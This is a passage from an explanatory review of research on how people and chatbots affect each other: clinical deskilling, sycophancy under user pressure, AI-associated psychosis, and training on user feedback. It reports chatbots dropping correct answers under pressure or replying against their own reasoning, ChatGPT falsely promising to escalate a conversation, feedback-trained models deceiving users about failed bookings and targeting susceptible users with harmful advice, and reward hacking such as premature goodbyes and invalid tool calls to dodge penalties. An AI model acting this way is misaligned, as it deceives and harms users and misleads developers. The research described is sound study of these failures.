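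Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, which is also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. This makes a change in the patients look more likely. If the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both have fallen. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, their own detection must have fallen by more than the AI improved it. Budzyń and colleagues favour this second explanation and conclude that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

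They also mention regression to the mean, because the two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell the most. This could explain differences between clinics, but not a fall in all four unless rates were unusually high overall in the first period. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. However, these are too rare for the study to rule out a change.

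A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had an AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the levels in the two studies are not comparable, but the changes are:

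| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Without adjustment for differences between patients, the odds that an experienced Norwegian doctor found a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the AI as before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90). The experienced Norwegian doctors are therefore unlikely to have had a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they could have had a smaller one.

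Both results can be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Doctors with decades of experience seem more likely to have relaxed for a few months than to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI much, since it did not raise their detection rate even while they had it.

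The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. They had done up to 1,000 colonoscopies when the trial began and were still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI stayed steady over three years, but learning over time could have hidden a loss of skill there too.

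### Habits that outlast the AI

A fall in performance after someone loses an AI does not prove that the AI has changed them. A person who works more slowly without a calculator may be just as good at arithmetic as before. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, therefore define the after-effect of an AI by comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

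after-effect = later performance of people who used the AI − later performance of similar people with a different history

The different history can be working without AI or using it in another way. By this definition, neither colonoscopy study measured an after-effect, because both compared doctors with their own earlier results.

One experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss did have such a comparison. Vicente and colleagues trained 86 medical students to classify images by their mix of dark and light cells, some with a simulated AI and some without. The AI was right about most images but always wrong about one difficult kind. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the AI got that kind wrong 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. They also carried the mistake over to ambiguous images that they had never seen, where 76% of their answers matched the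 AI's error, compared with 39% in the other group.

On the remaining images, the students who had used the AI did slightly better, with an error rate of about 0% instead of 2%. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the students may have learned from the AI to draw the line between the two categories in a slightly different place, which could explain both results. This shift is more specific than a general loss of skill, and a test of average accuracy on easy images would have missed it.

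People who inherit an AI's errors would be worse at checking that AI, because they would miss the same things it does. Withdrawing a faulty AI would not remove its errors at once, because some of its users would go on making them. How long they would do so in a hospital is unknown, because the experiment used a simple artificial task and doctors would get other training.

Feedback during training might help people keep what is useful in an AI's advice and discard the rest. In an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, medical students received AI advice alone, advice with a confidence level, or advice followed by the correct answer. Later, without AI, the group that had received correct answers was right on 55.8% of the cases that depended on a sign nobody had explained to them, compared with 48.0% and 46.2% for the other two groups. However, the correct answer to all these cases was "positive",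 so that group may just have become more likely to answer "positive". It did worse than the others on the remaining cases, and overall accuracy was 65% to 66% in all three groups.

People often cite a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues as evidence that chatbots harm learning. High-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT chatbot, with a version designed as a tutor, or with neither, and then took an exam without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 0.14 and the tutor by 0.36. On the exam, students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 0.05 lower.

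Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods better suited to an experiment with only 44 classrooms. The confidence interval for the ordinary chatbot's effect on the exam then ran from −0.12 to +0.02, so the harm could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the practice gains did not carry over to the exam. For the tutor, the interval excludes an exam gain of more than 0.033, less than a tenth of the gain in practice. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what the students could do alone. However, the exam came minutes after the practice, so the experiment did not measure skills months later.

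AI use can also have lasting benefits. Corbett and Tangen recruited 375 people who firmly believed a common misconception about psychology. Some discussed it with an AI that tailored its corrections to them, some read a textbook correction, and some discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The tailored conversation weakened the misconception more than the textbook did at first. Two months later, both groups that had received corrections still believed it less than the neutral-topic group.

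## Can a user's reactions change a chatbot's behaviour within a conversation?

People's habits with an AI may take months to change. A chatbot's answers can change within minutes, because the user's reactions become part of the text from which it produces its next reply. Each time the user sends a message, the software passes the language model the conversation so far, including the developer's instructions, everything the user has written and the chatbot's own replies. The model generates a reply that fits this text. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, write this process as

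y_t = M(h_{t−1})

Here y_t is the reply on turn t, M is the model and h_{t−1} is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. Only h changes during the conversation, growing with each message. What happens in one conversation therefore doesn't affect the next, unless the chatbot carries over notes.

In an invented example, a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the chatbot correctly answers that they don't, because viruses cause colds. The user objects that antibiotics have always worked for them. The chatbot repeats its answer and adds that most colds clear up without treatment. The user replies that their doctor prescribes antibiotics every winter and that they are tired of lectures. The chatbot apologises and says that antibiotics may help some people. When the user concludes that antibiotics do work for them, the chatbot agrees and suggests asking for a prescription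 earlier next time.

The user has given no good evidence that antibiotics cure colds. But the conversation now contains several objections, an apology and a concession, and agreeing fits that text better than returning to the first answer. Training on people's ratings also makes chatbots more likely to agree.

### How often chatbots abandon correct answers

Tang and colleagues measured how long chatbots hold out. Their simulated user, a language model playing the part of a person, never gave up a false belief and had to make a new argument on every turn. For each chatbot, 100 conversations began with a question that assumed a false fact, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Another 100 began with a question that assumed a stereotype. A conversation ended when the chatbot stated the user's belief as a general truth, or after 25 turns. The table gives the percentage of conversations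 in which each chatbot had given way:

| Chatbot | False facts: wrong from the start | False facts: by turn 5 | False facts: by turn 10 | False facts: by turn 25 | Stereotypes: by turn 5 | Stereotypes: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

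The later figures for false facts include the few questions that the chatbot got wrong from the start.

These totals could only rise, because each conversation ended the first time the chatbot gave way. Even if every challenge had the same 4% chance of success, at least one of 24 challenges would succeed 62% of the time. The conversations in which the chatbots had not yet given way are a better test of whether they became easier to persuade. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 34% of these conversations between turns 6 and 10, but in 7% between turns 21 and 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 27% and 17%. The chatbots probably gave way first on the facts where they were weakest. So a user who keeps arguing about a fact will usually get the chatbot to give way, but this experiment does not show that each objection makes the next one more effective.

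Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns or find a new argument each time. When the researchers replaced the simulated user with a fixed script of objections, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by turn 5 in 20% of conversations instead of 50%. A person who only repeats the same complaint may therefore succeed less often than the table suggests. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and scored the replies, although a human checker agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed.

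The test was lenient in one respect. One chatbot advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them. This did not count as giving way, because the chatbot had not stated the stereotype as a fact.

All four chatbots resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that can read images. In multi-turn tests, five models had sycophancy rates of 27% to 96% on pathology images and 0.2% to 37% on questions about stereotypes. Pathology images are also hard to read, so the models may have started with weaker answers.

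Some chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and these often gave way even though that reasoning still contained the right answer. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, it included the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases where the model gave way. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning called agreeing about the traffic lights a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found the same pattern over eight turns of pressure. Teaching a model more facts would probably not fix these failures. A developer could look for them by comparing the reasoning with the reply, but only if the reasoning is a reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

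### Which reactions have the most effect?

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, chatbots weakened their answers after 44% of emotional appeals, 26% of appeals to credibility (such as claiming that everybody knows something), 22% of plain disagreements and 20% of logical fallacies. The simulated user chose its own tactics. If it used emotional appeals when a chatbot's answers were already weakening, those appeals would look more effective than they are.

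The content of an objection matters too. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when a question has a short factual answer, the wrong answer the user proposes accounts for almost all of the effect. An empty challenge such as "Are you sure?" can still make a model drop a correct answer, but it does not make the model correct a wrong one. Asking a chatbot to reconsider is therefore a poor way to check it. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a challenge makes it drop ten of those answers without correcting any others, 70 correct answers remain.

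*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on three small open models. Repeating a wrong opinion over several rounds changed more correct answers than stating it once. Empty pushback changed 39% of Llama's answers, 11% of Mistral's and 0.8% of Gemma's. A user who has learned how one chatbot responds to doubt may therefore misjudge another.

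### When the user is in distress

A chatbot that gives in to a user in an argument about traffic lights is unlikely to do them much harm, but agreeing with someone who believes that strangers are controlling their thoughts is more dangerous. A chatbot can acknowledge that person's fear without confirming the belief. *FIGS* (2026) argues that tests should score these two responses separately, because a test that treats all sympathy as sycophancy would penalise chatbots for being kind.

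Several researchers have proposed that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can reinforce each other. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes how Dohnány and colleagues call this a "technological folie à deux", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. In their account, the user brings an unusual idea and may also be lonely or losing touch with reality. The chatbot agrees and develops the idea in words that suit the user, and this feedback loop strengthens the user's conviction. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a similar mechanism and add that chatbots can invent supporting facts.

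*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot can draw a user into delusion by mentioning only true facts, if it selects those that support what the user already believes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that their colleagues are plotting against them, and the chatbot mentions five true facts, each twice as likely if there is a plot as if there is none. If these were a fair sample of independent facts, the person should raise the probability to 78%. If the chatbot picked them to match the suspicion, they are much weaker evidence, but a person who did not know this would still arrive at 78%.

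In real conversations, some users take an active part. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the messages of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, pasted it into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had created a kind of consciousness. Another user presented articles and other people's accounts as evidence against a belief the user held, and the chatbot dismissed the evidence.

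*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words exchanged between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. The episode lasted nearly a month. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on for internal review.

### Do chatbots cause mental illness?

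The experiments leave little doubt that chatbots agree too readily, but clinicians disagree about whether this can make a healthy person ill. Østergaard (2026) argues in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* that it can. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently supported this belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

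Doctors found no sign of an earlier illness or drug use, so this case is hard to explain by either. But mania often first appears in young adults and can make people talk more and sleep less, so his intense use of ChatGPT could have been partly an early symptom.

Other case reports have more obvious explanations for the illness besides the chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), a drug caused the patient's mania, and the chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital, she also had a fever and had not been sleeping. The 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) had been diagnosed with psychosis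 before his chatbot use escalated. In cases like these, the chatbot may have made the illness worse without starting it.

A study of medical records supports that view. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there and classified 28 (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the subject of the delusions in 21%, so it might have set off new symptoms in at most four patients.

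The true number could be much higher than 28, because a doctor who never asked about chatbots would have had nothing to record. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But chatbot use was growing too, and doctors were probably becoming more likely to ask about it, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible.

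Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, says that people in the early stages are looking for an explanation of strange experiences, which makes them especially vulnerable to a chatbot that offers one. On this view, chatbots could do serious harm by pushing people with mild symptoms into a crisis, even if they never made a healthy person psychotic.

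*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established that chatbots cause it. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes researchers' plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which may provide better evidence. If signs of illness usually appear in the records before heavy chatbot use begins, that would be evidence against chatbots being the original cause.

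Studies of wellbeing cover milder and more common effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. But people may also turn to a chatbot because their social lives are getting worse.

Random assignment avoids that problem. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students with access to a wellbeing app than among those without it. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions. The results for the app and for companions can both be right, because an app designed to improve wellbeing differs from a companion character, and people who choose a companion may differ from students in a trial. The randomised study in *How AI and Human Behaviors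 Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) compared text with voice and personal with non-personal conversations. This comparison can show which kinds of use are better or worse, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these figures into about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users. At the same rates, that would mean at least 700,000 people with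 possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other groups.

These are people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, and many of them would have been distressed without it. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, and about three in seven of those flags would be false alarms.

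### Safeguards in long conversations

The longer a conversation lasts, the more a user's beliefs and the chatbot's earlier replies can outweigh the developer's instructions. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as saying that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, a chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but breaks its own rules after many messages.

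Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested this with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave newer models the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the next reply. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the shorter history and 41.1% of the time with 350 more earlier messages.

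After allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved badly in the conversation, Moore and colleagues found that another 100 messages raised the rate of delusion-related replies, such as those endorsing a false belief, by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. The method captures only half of the feedback loop, because the user in the transcript never responds to the new model's reply. A better first reply might have changed the rest of the conversation.

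A long conversation can also make a chatbot safer, since it contains more evidence that something is wrong. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports on a test with a simulated delusional user in which the safer models became more cautious as conversations went on. The effect of a conversation's length therefore depends on whether a model treats the user's earlier messages as warning signs or as a story to continue.

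Some warning signs are spread over several conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that clinicians see some users drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single turning point. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that, in rare, high-risk situations, writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. The company reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

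### What have newer models improved?

The broadest comparison comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. The newer models almost never encouraged suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, so they may have behaved differently in the apps most people used.

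The conversations from real users also show progress. When the models answered the same messages, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's scored replies showed delusion-related behaviour, 69% lower than the 50.3% for GPT-4o, the source of most of the original replies. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%, which would make the reduction 82%. But Moore and colleagues had selected conversations that went badly, so almost any new reply was likely to look better than the originals.

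Newer models did worse on some measures. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (about 50% against 32.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to show relationship behaviours such as expressing romantic feelings (27.0% against 13.6%).

OpenAI's own figures depend heavily on the measure. On its automated test of difficult mental health conversations, an October 2025 update raised GPT-5's score from 27% to 92%. When clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesired responses. The two results don't contradict each other, because they used different older models for comparison, but the clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated score might suggest. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

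The remaining failures often involve distress that the user does not state directly. In Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models still help with tasks such as farewell notes when they should have detected the danger. Chatbots also fail after recognising distress. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help. Transluce found that newer models directed users to help more often than older ones, so chatbots may have improved while still falling short.

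Even a referral can be a misleading measure of success. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit in which a simulated user accepted ChatGPT's advice to call a crisis line. The user then claimed to be in an ambulance and finally at the hospital, apparently typing the whole time. ChatGPT responded positively without pointing out that the story made little sense.

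## What happens when an AI is trained on its users' reactions?

A user's reactions during a conversation leave the model itself unchanged, but a developer can also train the model on them.

### From ratings to behaviour

Training on feedback usually has three steps. First, people compare two replies or rate one, for example with a thumbs-up. The developer then trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. Finally, the chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the chatbot can move from its behavior before this training.

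Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit. A common type of reward model assumes that the chance that people prefer reply y to reply y′ depends only on the difference in their rewards, r:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

In an idealised version of training, the probability of each reply afterwards is proportional to

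(probability of the reply before training) × e^(β·r)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. Raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, which makes its reward 0.41 higher. If the chatbot agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. Stronger training can therefore make agreement far more common than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

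If raters prefer the correction, the same process makes corrections more common. To see which happens in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions on which a user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that accepted the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Accepting the error earned a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

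Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings, because a user may believe the mistake in their own question, while a paid rater reading the conversation may recognize it. They have not tested this.

As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the chatbot's rate of agreement at 20%. But the developer would need software that can recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training could teach the chatbot to exploit any mistakes the software makes.

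### How a small minority can change the answers

Average ratings can hide large differences between users. In an invented example, most users approve of candid answers 70% of the time and flattering ones 65% of the time. A minority approve of candid answers 30% of the time and flattering ones 95% of the time. If the minority is 5% of users, average approval depends on the model's policy:

| Policy | Calculation | Average approval |
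|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% | 68.0% |
| Flattering with everyone | 0.95 × 65% + 0.05 × 95% | 66.5% |
| Flattering only with the minority | 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 95% | 71.25% |

If a model cannot tell users apart, training would favour candour as long as the minority who prefer flattery make up less than about 7.1% of users. Above that share, training would favour flattering everyone, so most users would get answers they like less. If the model can recognise the minority, training would favour flattering only them.

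The model does not have to recognise the minority accurately. Flattering a user raises expected approval whenever the chance that they belong to the minority exceeds the same 7.1%. If a phrase appears in messages from 20% of the minority and 10% of other users, someone who writes it has a 9.5% chance of belonging to the minority. Training would therefore favour flattering everyone who uses the phrase, although about nine in ten of them prefer candour.

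The minority's effect on training depends on its share of the ratings, which may be larger than its share of users. If 5% of users rate answers three times as often as everyone else, they supply 13.6% of the ratings, which is enough for the AI to learn to flatter everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

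The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the increase in sycophancy they caused.

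Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

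The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured thumbs ratings and usage, much the same kind of data OpenAI had added to training. In the invented example, a model that learned to flatter only the minority would raise approval from 68.0% to 71.25%, so an A/B test would favour releasing it, and testing more users would only make that result look more certain.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

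In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer more personalisation. Personalisation would let people who dislike flattery turn it off, but the information it uses could also help a model identify people who respond well to flattery.

### Models that learned whom to mislead

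Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode notes that sycophantic models may tailor their responses to their evaluators' quirks. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training can produce this behaviour even when very few people have the quirk.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or theft. Others asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. At first, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged users to act on their temptations, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

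The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users' background information implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, which means it could learn from other clues.

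Williams and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data | Harm fell little, but scores on standard safety tests improved |
| Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training | Harm often fell, but some of what remained was subtler |
| Using the discarded conversations as examples of what to avoid | No consistent advantage over discarding them |

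In the booking conversations, discarding harmful examples stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. Instead, it began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model often failed to classify this as harmful. In the therapy conversations, the second model removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot could still learn the harmful behaviour from borderline examples that the second model missed.

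Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, probably because the tests contained none of the clues that set off the harmful replies. Reading the model's written reasoning would not have reliably revealed the targeting, since that reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. A developer could still look for this behaviour by testing the model on conversations like those in its training data, with users who differ only in how susceptible they seem.

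The researchers chose the simulated users' preferences, and real people may reveal less about themselves than a written list of character traits does. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real users are susceptible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when Williams and colleagues trained them in the same way.

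### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people could add to replies from Meta AI. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. Hearts are therefore a sign of continued use, but people may keep using a chatbot because it helps them or because they depend on it.

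The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied the weight for hearts. In an A/B test with at least a million messages for each version, the results were:

| Weight for hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
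|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated every message as independent even though one person can send many.

The word "bye" became more common because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The chatbot could earn a higher predicted score by saying goodbye, whether or not the user had finished. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The training also made the chatbot's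 tone more cheerful.

The reward model for hearts sometimes penalised refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns them down, even for a good reason. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering out data that discouraged safe behaviour helped only a little, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the remaining pressure against safe behaviour. Safety scores still fell in both versions. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a user's approval may be an especially poor guide to their long-term interests.

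User feedback on a different chatbot gives some support to that concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

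In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a thumbs-up more often than average. The people who choose to rate conversations may not be typical, and a thumbs-up may have been for another part of the reply. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Training on such user ratings without correction would probably make some of these conversations more common.

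### When feedback corrects errors

Users notice mistakes that developers miss, and training on their reactions can help correct them. The best case for this comes from programming, where people can often see whether the AI's work is good. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its code-completion model on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

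Cursor uses a similar method for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' responses, trains Composer on them and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

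This training also led to reward hacking. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool requests, so the agent learned to make such requests on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The developers fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than an artificial test, and that each attempt to cheat shows the developers what to repair.

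That argument works best when cheating annoys the user. Users soon complain about an agent that stops editing code, but they may reward a chatbot that flatters them. The argument also depends on users noticing the mistake.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how much it matters whether users can see the result. A very small language model did simulated shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. When the training used the true results, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. In another version, a second model read the simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts had succeeded. The scores of three of five copies of the shopping model then fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. Each of these three copies had trained on one to three failed attempts after which the user had politely thanked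 it for trying.

A stricter reader, which ignored unclear reactions, kept the scores of four of five copies between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but they fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 because it accepted so few examples. In simulated customer service, even reading reactions correctly was not enough, because customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. They thanked it for failed attempts, which made up 80% of the examples it learned from. A larger model would probably not collapse after three bad examples, but it would have the same problem with customers who do not know that it has failed.

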